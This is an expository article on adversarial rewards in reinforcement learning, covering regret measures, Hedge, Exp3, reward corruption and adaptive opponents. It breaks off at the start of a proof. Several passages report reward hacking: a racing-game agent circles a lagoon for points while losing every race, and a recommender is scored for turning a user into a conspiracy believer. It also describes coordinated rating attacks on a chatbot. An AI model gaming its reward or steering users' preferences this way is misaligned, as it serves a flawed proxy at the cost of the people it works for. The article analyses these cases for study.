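# Adversarial reward sequences and the robustness of reinforcement learning agents to changing rewards

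## What it means to learn from rewards that someone else chooses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by acting and receiving rewards, which are numbers that measure how well each action went. Introductory accounts usually assume that the rewards come from a process that may be noisy but stays the same over time. In the adversarial setting, the rewards may instead follow any pattern within a bounded range, including the one an opponent would choose to hurt the agent most.

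Learning from rewards that someone else chooses need not involve an actual enemy. For example, a router may send each packet of data across a network by one of several routes and receive a higher reward when the packet arrives sooner. The delay depends on how much traffic other people have put on the same route. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) used this as their practical example in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, because no fixed distribution is likely to describe the delays.

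An advertiser buying space on web pages faces something closer to a real contest. Large ad exchanges now run first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. If the space is worth $v$ to the advertiser, the bid is $b$ and the highest rival bid is $m$, the reward is $v-b$ when $b \ge m$ and zero otherwise. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* that rivals may change their bids in response to the advertiser's own. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Bid Optimally and Efficiently in Adversarial First-price Auctions* that some bidders or sellers may try to exploit a particular advertiser. Many of the rivals are now programs too, often supplied by the auction platform, according to Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*.

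Finally, suppose a company keeps training a chatbot on its users' ratings, so that the users set the rewards. Their tastes may change, or a group of them may agree to rate false answers highly.

### The learning loop

At each step, the agent observes the current situation, or state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for picking actions in each state is its policy, which may involve chance (for example, search with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1). The standard mathematical model of this interaction is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain any information about the past that affects what happens next.

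Sutton and Barto's textbook has a good small example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, which drains the battery, or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols; the values below keep the arithmetic simple.

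| Battery | Action | Average reward | Battery at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 3 | High or low, with equal chance |
| High | Wait | 1 | High |
| Low | Search | 0 | Low after finding 3 cans, or high after a rescue costing 3, with equal chance |
| Low | Wait | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | High |

An episode is one run from a start state to an end, after which everything resets. Suppose each episode lasts three steps and begins with a high battery. A robot that follows the policy "search when high, recharge when low" earns 3 at the first step. At the second step the battery is still high half the time, so the average reward is 1.5. At the third step the battery is high with probability 3/4, because a robot that recharged at the second step is back to high, so the average reward is 2.25. The average total is 6.75, compared with 3 for a robot that always waits.

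Suppose the office staff start carrying their cans to the robot, so that waiting brings in 3 cans a step and searching with a high battery brings in only 1. The battery behaves as before, so the transition probabilities are the same and only the rewards have changed. The searching policy, which used to be the better one, now earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 per episode, while always waiting earns 9.

Sutton and Barto count the computation of the reward as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside a robot, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to alter it at will. This leaves open who else can alter the reward.

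Without the battery, the problem is simpler because there is only one state, and the agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different payouts. The router's problem has this form if we ignore the effect of its own packets on later congestion.

### Why averaging works, and when it stops working

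In the classical bandit problem, each action has its own reward distribution. Every time the agent takes an action, the reward is drawn independently from that action's distribution. The agent doesn't know the distributions, but it can estimate each action's mean reward by averaging the rewards it has received from that action. By the law of large numbers, these averages converge to the true means as the draws accumulate.

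Suppose the router has two routes and earns 1 for a packet that arrives on time and 0 for a late one. Route A delivers 80% of packets on time and route B 50%. After 100 packets on each, the two averages will typically be off by about 0.04 and 0.05. These errors are small compared with the gap of 0.3, so the averages are fairly strong evidence that A is better. The router still needs to explore early on, since one late packet could otherwise make it stop using the better route for good, but a packet from last month remains as informative as one from this morning.

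Then the traffic changes. Say the router has sent 1,000 packets by route A, with an average of 0.8, and 100 by route B, with an average of 0.5. From this point on, congestion cuts A's on-time rate to 20%. A router that simply follows the higher average carries on using A. After $n$ more packets A's average is about

$$\frac{800 + 0.2\,n}{1000 + n},$$

and this doesn't come down to 0.5 until $n = 1000$. Over those thousand packets the router delivers about 200 on time, where route B would have delivered about 500. Experience makes the problem worse: with 10,000 good packets behind it, the router would need 10,000 bad ones to change its choice.

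A change in the other direction is harder to detect. Suppose A stays at 80% and B improves from 50% to 95%. The router isn't using B, so its average for B stays at 50% no matter how long it keeps using A.

Giving more weight to recent rewards helps with both problems if the router also keeps trying B occasionally. But how much more weight to give them depends on how fast the rewards are expected to change, and an opponent can change them at a different speed.

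### What the reward stands for, and how much of it the agent sees

In the router and advertiser examples, the reward is the goal itself, and a late packet is a real loss whatever caused the delay. But the chatbot company wants answers that serve its users, and a rating is only evidence of that. The true reward is the quantity by which people will finally judge the agent's behaviour, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. Sutton and Barto illustrate the danger of a gap between them with chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game.

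How a robust agent should respond to a change in rewards depends on why they changed. Suppose that ratings for one style of a chatbot's answers fall by half overnight. The chatbot should change its style if users now need something different, but keep it if a few hundred accounts have coordinated to vote it down. The training process receives the same ratings in both cases, so choosing the right response requires an assumption about where they came from.

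Feedback also varies in how many of the possible actions it covers. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates this with examples. An investor who buys one stock each morning can look up in the evening how every other stock did. This is called full information, because the agent sees the rewards of all the actions it could have taken. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but nothing about the headlines it didn't show. This is called bandit feedback. Some feedback falls in between, as when a shop makes a sale at one price and can infer that any lower price would also have sold.

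In the game that Auer and his co-authors defined in 1995, the adversary starts each round by fixing a reward for every action. The player then picks an action without knowing those rewards, and afterwards sees either all of them or just its own. This order matters because an adversary that could wait for the player's choice could give that choice a reward of zero every time, and no method of play would earn anything.

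### External regret, worked by hand

How should one grade an agent when the rewards can be anything? Total reward won't do, because an adversary can make every action pay badly and then even perfect play earns little. The usual answer is to compare the agent with some simple alternative on the *same* rewards. External regret uses the best single action, chosen with hindsight:

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

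Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $r_t(a)$ is the reward action $a$ would have given in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the agent took.

In a simple version of the advertiser example, each space is worth 10 and the only possible bids are 5 and 7, so a win brings a profit of 5 or 3. The platform reveals the highest rival bid after each auction, as Google Ad Manager does according to Han and colleagues, so the advertiser has full information. The advertiser first bids 7, then in each later round makes whichever bid would have earned more in total over the rounds so far. With full information, this is the same as the averaging rule.

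| Round | Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding 5 | Profit from bidding 7 | Advertiser's bid | Advertiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **15** | | **9** |

After round 1, the low bid has a total of 5 and the high bid has a total of 3, so the advertiser switches to bidding 5 and loses to a rival bid of 6. The low bid's total is still 5 but the high bid's is now 6, so the advertiser switches back to 7 and overpays. The same thing happens in rounds 3 and 4. The best fixed bid, 7, would have earned 15 and the advertiser earned 9, so its external regret is 15 − 9 = 6. It would have earned more by keeping either bid throughout.

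The advertiser's rule is mechanical, so a rival who knew it could have worked out each bid in advance and produced this sequence on purpose. The rivals in this table could also have produced it without any planning.

This definition of regret compares the agent with one fixed bid, which is a modest standard. Someone who knew each rival bid beforehand would have earned 19 by switching bids at the right moments, and other kinds of regret compare the agent with that result. The calculation also assumes that the rival bids would have stayed the same whatever the advertiser did. If the advertiser had bid 7 every time, rivals who adapt might have bid differently, and the advertiser might not have earned 15. Auer and colleagues noticed this in 1995 and called the definition "a bit strange" when the adversary reacts to the player.

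With only bandit feedback, the advertiser would know nothing about the profits beyond the last column, so it could not compute its regret or use the running totals to choose a bid.

A learner does well by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero. It can still do well after one bad stretch of five auctions, but not if it incurs a regret of 6 in every five auctions forever.

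### Where the adversarial view came from

The idea comes from the theory of repeated games and is older than most of machine learning. James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, published the founding paper in 1957. He asked how someone who plays the same game repeatedly can do nearly as well as the best constant strategy in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes his answer. At each stage, the player responds to the record of the opponent's past moves with a smoothed version of the best response. The unsmoothed version is called fictitious play, and it is the rule the advertiser used with such poor results in the table.

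(Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in China during the war. One of his methods there was to search the records for days that resembled the present one and forecast whatever had usually come next. In the interview he agreed that this was something like playing against the past.)

David Blackwell studied repeated games in which each round gives the player a list of numbers instead of one, and asked when the player can steer the average of these lists into a chosen target region. This is the theory of approachability. According to *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020), Blackwell reduced regret minimisation to a problem of this kind in 1954. For the advertiser's table, the list has one number for each fixed bid, recording how far the advertiser's total is below that bid's total. After five rounds the list is (1, 6), or an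 average of (0.2, 1.2) per round. Having no regret in the long run means steering that average into the region where neither number is above zero.

Hannan's paper had little influence for decades. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi partly blame its cryptic style and notation, and they mention two papers from the early 1990s whose authors used Hannan's strategies without knowing they were his. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered his results in the 1990s. "Hannan consistency" is now a standard name for the property that regret per round goes to zero.

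The bandit problem had developed separately. Herbert Robbins, under whom Hannan had begun his research, posed its classical form, in which each slot machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire combined the two lines of research in their 1995 paper. Their gambler still sees only the payout of the machine just played, but an adversary with unlimited computing power controls all the payouts. They credited Baños and Megiddo with earlier strategies for playing an unknown game, but called those strategies extremely inefficient.

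The journal version, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), gives each machine an arbitrary sequence of rewards at the start, one for each time step. The gambler knows only that the rewards lie in a bounded range. The paper calls the gap between the gambler's total reward and that of the best single machine "weak regret", because it also studies harder comparisons. Its basic algorithm for keeping weak regret small is Exp3.

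## Deciding who controls the rewards and what to measure against

Exp3 keeps external regret small when the rewards are real payoffs, whatever pattern they follow. This suits a router but may be the wrong goal for a chatbot whose ratings somebody is faking. Anyone building an agent therefore has to decide first who controls the rewards, because that determines how to measure the agent's success.

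| Who controls the rewards | Example | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary sets the true reward | Rival bidders determine what each bid earns | Low external regret on the rewards that occurred, or low policy regret if the adversary reacts to the agent |
| The true reward is stable, but someone alters what the agent observes | Fake accounts rate a chatbot's answers | Low regret counted in true rewards, with a loss that grows slowly with the amount of tampering |
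| The proxy reward is fixed but wrong | A racing game gives points for hitting targets | High true reward under every true reward that is still plausible |
| The true reward itself changes | Users start to need a different kind of answer | Low dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the best choice at each moment |

The racing game is a real case from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The agent learned to steer its boat in circles around a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The paper classes this as the same problem as tampering, since in both cases the observed reward differs from the true one. It helps a designer to keep the two apart, because a tamperer usually has a limited number of fake accounts, whereas the points in the lagoon are wrong on every lap.

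### One drop in reward, several explanations

Suppose a chatbot can answer each question at length or briefly, and each answer gets a rating between 0 and 1. For the first 1,000 rounds, long answers get 0.9 and short ones get 0.5. After that, long answers get 0.1 and short ones still get 0.5.

If the users have changed and a long answer really is worth only 0.1 to them, the chatbot should switch to short answers, because each long answer is now worth 0.4 less than a short one. If instead a group of accounts is voting down long answers that are still worth 0.9 to everyone else, the chatbot should keep giving long answers, since switching would lose 0.4 per answer.

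Suppose the chatbot gives short answers in $k$ of the next 1,000 rounds. It loses $0.4(1000-k)$ if the goal has changed and $0.4k$ if the ratings are false. These losses add up to 400 for any $k$, so at least one of them is 200 or more. No learning rule can avoid this, because the chatbot sees the same ratings in both cases and so behaves the same way. Splitting its answers evenly minimizes its worst-case loss, and it then loses 200 in either case.

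The company may also have repaired a fault in its rating software at round 1,000, in which case long answers were always worth 0.1 and the first thousand ratings were wrong. Or the ratings may be true payoffs that an adversary controls. In that case, short answers are better for now, but the chatbot should keep trying long ones because their payoff may not stay at 0.1.

The choice of measure matters even when the cause is known. Suppose the users did change. Over all 2,000 rounds, giving only long answers would earn 900 + 100 = 1,000, and giving only short answers would also earn 1,000. A chatbot that never switches therefore has an external regret of zero, but its dynamic regret is 400, because switching at the right moment would have earned 900 + 500 = 1,400.

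Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of the problem with tampering. In their model, an MDP has a true reward for each state and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and regret counts only true rewards. They showed that, with no limits on the corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

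The proof pairs each possible world $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$. A state with true reward $r$ in the first world has true reward $1-r$ in the second, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards come out the same. The agent therefore acts identically in both worlds. If $G_t$ is its expected total of true reward over $t$ steps, then

$$G_t(\mu) + G_t(\mu^-) = t,$$

so whatever the agent gains in one world it loses in the other. The chatbot's 400 is a small instance of this.

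### What can settle the question

The missing information has to come from outside the stream of rewards. One source is a setting where the reward is known to be correct, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors. For the chatbot, this might be a sample of answers graded by the company's own staff.

Agents can also use several independent reports on the same state. Everitt and colleagues show that a majority vote recovers the state's true reward if at most $q$ observers can be corrupt and more than $2q$ report on it, because the honest observers then outnumber the corrupt ones. A company with three separate panels of raters, at most one of them compromised, could trust a fall in reward to 0.1 if two panels reported it. But this assumes that only one panel can be compromised. If the company recruited all three through the same website, anyone who compromised one could probably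 compromise the others, and the majority would then report the false rating.

Limiting the amount of corruption isn't enough without the extra views. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no other observation can contradict a high reward from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues built a case with at most two corrupt states in which even an agent that reasons about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can do terribly. With ten states open to corruption, its average loss approaches 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

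An agent can also face a real opponent and false reports at the same time. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study a game in which an adversary sets the true reward of every action, the agent draws an action, and the adversary then alters the reward that the agent sees. The altered reward can't be treated as just another adversarial reward, because the alteration depends on which action the agent drew and so doesn't fit the model's rule for how an action's features determine its reward. The agent's regret is also still measured in the true rewards.

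The timing of the tampering also matters. Di and Gu call an adversary weak if it must commit to its changes before the agent draws an action, and strong if it can wait until afterward. A strong adversary with a limited corruption budget can save it for the rounds in which the agent takes an action it rarely tries, when a single false reward is most misleading.

### When the agent can change the goal

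Dynamic regret is a sensible standard when the goal changes by itself, but the right standard is much less clear when the agent can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP to cover changes the agent can cause. The model adds a person's "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can move the person from one $\theta$ to another.

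In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but once they have drawn him in, he rates it at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's opinion at that step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over any run of more than two steps the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time already use roughly this standard.

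Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids that outcome, but if Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, the best policy is to keep feeding them to him, even after he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each one either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour. Adding $\theta$ to the state doesn't help, since somebody still has to choose whose ratings count. The last row of the table therefore has no agreed standard of success for a system that can shape its users' preferences, and an engineer who picks one is making an ethical choice.

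### Adversaries that react

Bob's ratings depend on what the system has already done to him. Rewards that are true payoffs and don't involve anyone's preferences can also depend on the agent's past actions.

An oblivious adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, while an adaptive adversary sets them in response to what the agent has done. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, use the example of an investor whose trades are too small to move the market, which makes the market oblivious. The same market is adaptive for a large fund, whose trades move prices.

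Write $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the reward in round $t$ after the agent has taken actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. With an oblivious adversary this depends only on $a_t$. With an adaptive one it may depend on the whole list, and external regret becomes

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

The first sum gives the alternative action $a$ the rewards that followed from the agent's *actual* past, which is the oddity that Auer and colleagues had noticed in 1995. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed to measure policy regret instead:

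$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a,a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

Here the alternative gets the rewards it would have produced if the agent had played it from the start. (By this measure a system that converts Bob does very well, so policy regret is only appropriate when the rewards are true payoffs.)

An example from the same paper, restated here in terms of rewards, shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and the first round gives no reward. Every later round gives a reward of 0 if the agent started with left and 1 if it started with right, whatever it does after the first round. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that starts with left receives a total reward of 0. Its external regret is 0, since no action in any later round would have given more. Its policy regret is 999, because always playing right would have given a total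 of 999.

The agent gets only one first move, so it can't learn from the mistake. Randomising doesn't protect it either, because the adversary may know the agent's algorithm and can make the more likely first move the bad one. The expected policy regret is then at least half of 999, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No algorithm can do better than linear policy regret against every adaptive adversary.

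Arora and colleagues also point out that an agent can lower its external regret by making the alternatives worse. If some action always provokes the adversary into making every choice bad in the next round, then repeating that action keeps external regret small even though the agent does badly.

In another example, aimed at Exp3, the adversary runs its own copy of the algorithm and assigns each action a loss equal to the probability that Exp3 would choose it. Exp3 ends up spreading its choices evenly and keeps losing at a constant rate. An agent that stuck to one action would have lost less and less, because the copy would have learned to avoid that action.

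Exp3 nevertheless has a published regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ against adaptive adversaries. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain that this is not a contradiction, because the bound is on external regret. What it means for an algorithm to be safe against adaptive adversaries therefore depends on which regret the theorem uses.

### Adversaries that forget

The left-or-right adversary penalizes a bad first move in every later round. If an adversary's rewards instead depend only on the agent's current action and previous $m$ actions, the agent can recover from its mistakes, and policy regret can grow more slowly than $T$.

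Arora and colleagues achieve this with a simple change to an existing bandit algorithm. The agent divides the rounds into batches of length $\tau$, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$. It repeats one action throughout each batch, then gives the algorithm the batch's average reward as if it came from a single round. During the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous action. After that, the rewards are those the current action would have received if the agent had always played it.

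Longer batches waste fewer rounds on these transitions, but they also give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. The transitions add at most $m$ to the regret per batch, or $mT/\tau$ in total. Over $T/\tau$ batches, the algorithm's own regret is about $\sqrt{T/\tau}$ in batch averages, which is $\sqrt{\tau T}$ in rounds. With $\tau = T^{1/3}$, both terms are of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this means batches of 100 rounds and a regret of about 10,000, whereas $\sqrt{T}$ would be 1,000.

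*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. This holds even if the adversary fixes its rewards in advance and responds to the agent only by subtracting 1 each time it changes action. The proof uses an idea that appears in a simpler form in the paper by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues. The rewards of two actions wander up and down together, with one action always slightly better. An agent that stays with one action sees only the wandering, so it has to switch to learn which action is better. In a million rounds with a gap of 0.01, it needs on the order of 10,000 switches to find the better action, and loses 10,000 in reward by making them. If it doesn't make them, it risks losing 0.01 a round for a million rounds, which is also 10,000.

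The two papers together give the following growth rates for policy regret, up to logarithmic factors.

| Adversary | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious, with a charge for each switch | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers a fixed number of past actions, at least two | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers everything | $T$ | $T$ |

(The lower bound behind the full-information entry in the third row lets the range of the losses drift slowly over time.)

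An agent can have low policy regret without having low external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example. If the agent's last two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching to another. If they were different, it earns 0 whatever it does. The table gives the averages per round for three ways of playing with actions A and B.

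| Sequence | Earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A … | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A B A B … | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A A B B … | 1/2 | −1/8 | 0 |

Repeating A earns as much as any strategy can, yet it has high external regret, because deviating in any single round would have earned 1. Alternating has no external regret but earns nothing. Playing each action twice in succession, as in the last row, earns 1/2 per round and has no regret of either kind, so the paper's conclusion that no sequence can do well by both measures is too strong for these payoffs. The example still shows that an algorithm designed for low external regret can settle on the worst behaviour available.

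Arora, Dinitz and their co-authors also study opponents that pursue their own interests. They show that if two players both use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if a few different moves by the other player would change its behaviour only slightly, as is true of Exp3. An advertiser bidding against one other learner of this kind may therefore be safe with a standard algorithm, but the theorem requires the rival's algorithm to be stable too, which the advertiser usually can't check.

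A good player in a repeated game responds to what the other side does, which a fixed action cannot do. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes *repeated policy regret*, which compares the agent with strategies that can react to the history of play, while the opponents react in turn.

### Opponents in games with states

A Markov game is an MDP with another player, whose actions affect both the rewards and the next state. The agent now chooses a whole policy for each episode, and the opponent can respond to the policies it has seen. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) asked when low policy regret is possible in this setting. An opponent with unlimited memory forces linear regret, as before, but limiting its memory is no longer enough to ensure low regret. If the opponent can change how it responds from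 one episode to the next, regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, even when the opponent ignores the agent's policies.

Even if the opponent also responds by the same rule in every episode, that rule may be arbitrary. Two policies that differ at one step in one state could provoke completely different responses, so the agent would have to try every policy separately. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{30}$.

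Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition they call consistency. If two policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. The agent then has to learn only one response for each combination of state, step and action, or 200 responses in the example. Under this condition, their algorithms have policy regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. This is slower than the $T^{2/3}$ of the bandit problem because the opponent's rule stays fixed, whereas the bandit lower bound relies on payoffs that drift over time. They argue that a self-interested opponent would have reason to be consistent, which is plausible for a rival company but less so for someone who only wants to do damage.

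In many applications the agent can't see the full state either. A network's defenders, for example, see only traces of what an attacker has done. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtains $\sqrt{T}$ policy regret in this setting too. The result requires the opponent to have limited memory and a fixed response rule, and its response must change smoothly as the agent's policy changes. The agent's observations over a short window must also carry enough information about the hidden state.

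The algorithm plays each policy for a long stretch of episodes. It discards the data from the first $m-1$ episodes, during which an opponent that responds to the last $m$ policies is still adjusting, and learns from the rest. It picks each policy by assuming the most favourable version of the game that still fits the data, and abandons the policy early if new data contradict that assumption. Without this early exit, the agent could spend most of its time on a policy it chose because of an overly optimistic assumption. Arora also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can beat $\sqrt{T}$ in general. The bound holds even against an opponent that does the same thing in every episode, where the difficulty comes from having to find the best policy.

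Arora extends the result to an opponent whose memory fades gradually. If each past episode counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the opponent's effective memory is about 10 episodes. Over a million episodes, the method then sets aside about 145 episodes at the start of each stretch. The theorems show how much experience an agent needs, but they don't give a practical way to use it. The main obstacle is computation. Planning in a partially observable environment is very hard even when the agent knows the rules, and this algorithm must also search over all the models that fit the data.

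### Three meanings of "adversarial reward model"

The phrase "adversarial reward model" can refer to three things. In the theory described so far, it is an assumption about who picks the rewards. Theorems bound the agent's regret under that assumption, and no one has to build the adversary.

In robust training, an adversarial reward can mean a worst-case reward that the training program computes. The program searches the reward functions that fit the evidence for the one under which the current policy does worst, then improves the policy against it. Uncertainty about what people want may be the only reason for doing this, with no opponent involved. The result protects the agent if the true reward is among the candidates.

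In language model training, a reward model is a model trained to score outputs, usually on human or AI preferences. An adversarial reward model has been trained against an attacker, which may be a person or another program, that looks for bad answers the model scores highly. Developers add those answers to the training data with corrected labels. The evidence for the model's robustness is usually its performance on attacks that someone has already tried.

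A guarantee for one of these doesn't carry over to the others. In particular, an agent with low regret against adversarial rewards is good at following whatever rewards it receives, including those produced by a flaw in its scorer.

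## Choosing among actions when an opponent sets the payoffs

The simplest game against an adversary is the bandit problem, here with $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. The payoffs are the true rewards and lie between 0 and 1. The opponent may have read the agent's code.

### Why the agent has to be unpredictable

If the code contains no randomness, the agent is as predictable as the advertiser who followed the running totals. The opponent can then set a payoff of 0 for the action the agent is about to take and 1 for all the others, so that the agent earns nothing. The agent takes at least one of the actions no more than $T/K$ times, and that action pays 1 in all the remaining rounds. The regret is therefore at least

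$$T - \frac{T}{K} = T\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With ten actions and 100,000 rounds, this is 90,000. Any rule that computes the next action from past rewards alone can fail this way.

Randomness helps because the opponent can know the agent's probabilities without knowing which action it will draw. But choosing uniformly at random forever is just as bad in the worst case. If one action always pays 1 and the others always pay 0, such an agent earns $T/K$ on average, and its expected regret is again $T(1-1/K)$. The agent has to shift its probabilities towards the actions that have done well, but slowly enough that the opponent can't exploit the change.

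### Hedge, for an agent that sees every payoff

Hedge, an algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, does this with full information. The agent keeps a total $S(a)$ of what each action would have earned so far, and repeats three steps:

1. Give each action $a$ the weight $e^{\eta S(a)}$.
2. Draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Look up what every action paid in this round and add it to the totals.

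The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent favours the current leader. At $\eta = 0$ the agent chooses uniformly at random, and at very large $\eta$ it effectively follows the leader.

Hedge would have helped the advertiser who kept switching between bids of 5 and 7 at the wrong moments. With $\eta = 0.1$, it bids 5 with probabilities 0.50, 0.55, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.45 in the five auctions. The cumulative profits of the two bids never differ by more than 2, so at this learning rate Hedge favours either bid only weakly. The expected profit is about 12.4, compared with 9 for the original rule, and the expected regret falls from 6 to 2.6.

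The agent can also get the same probabilities by multiplying each total by $\eta$, adding fresh random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and taking the action with the highest result. Hedge is therefore a smoothed best response of the kind Hannan proposed in 1957.

Its expected regret is at most $\sqrt{(T \ln K)/2}$. Over 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 339 for ten actions and only about 588 for a thousand.

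### Exp3, for an agent that sees only its own payoff

The router can't use Hedge, because it never learns how a packet would have fared on the other route. Exp3 fills the gap with estimates and then, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) puts it, applies Hedge to them. The algebra is easier with losses, so let $\ell_t(a) = 1 - r_t(a)$. The agent keeps an estimated total loss $\hat L(a)$ for each action, starting at zero. Each round goes as follows:

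1. Give each action the weight $e^{-\eta \hat L(a)}$, and divide by the sum of the weights to get its probability $p_t(a)$.
2. Draw an action $a_t$ from these probabilities and observe its loss.
3. Estimate the loss of every action. For the action taken, the estimate is $\hat\ell_t(a_t) = \ell_t(a_t)/p_t(a_t)$. For the others it is 0.
4. Add the estimates to the totals.

Dividing by the probability corrects for how seldom the agent looks at an action. An action with probability $p$ and loss $\ell$ gets the estimate $\ell/p$ with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. Its average estimate is

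$$p\cdot\frac{\ell}{p} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = \ell,$$

so the estimate is unbiased, even for actions the agent rarely takes. It can be extremely noisy, though. Its variance is $\ell^2(1-p)/p$. If an action has probability 0.01 and loss 1, the estimate is 0 in 99 rounds out of 100 and 100 in the other one.

The original algorithm of Auer and colleagues used rewards instead of losses. It also took a uniformly random action in a small fraction of the rounds, so that the agent would notice if an action started badly and improved later. Gilles Stoltz pointed out in 2005 that the bound on average regret doesn't need this extra exploration.

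### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the router has routes A and B, a late packet is a loss of 1, and $\eta = 0.5$.

| Round | Probability of A | Route drawn | Loss | Estimated loss of A | Estimated total for A | Estimated total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 1 | 1/0.50 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | A | 1 | 1/0.27 = 3.72 | 5.72 | 0 |

After round 1, A's weight is $e^{-0.5 \times 2} = 0.37$ and B's is still 1, so A's probability drops to 0.37/1.37 = 0.27. In round 2, the packet on B arrives on time. A loss of zero gives an estimate of zero, so the weights don't change. In round 3, the router draws A again, and the packet is late again. The estimated loss is 3.72 this time, because the router had only a 27% chance of choosing A. A's probability for round 4 falls to 0.054.

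If the router chose A again and the packet was late, the estimate would be about 18, and the probability of A would fall to roughly 1 in 177,000. After three late packets, the router would almost never choose A. A learning rate of 0.5 is far too high for a long game. For two routes and 100,000 rounds, the best value according to the theory is about 0.0026. At that rate, the first late packet would lower A's probability only from 0.5 to 0.4987.

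### Why the regret stays small

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, $W_t = \sum_a e^{-\eta \hat L_t(a)}$, where $\hat L_t(a)$ is the estimated total after round $t$. It follows *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), with some shortcuts.

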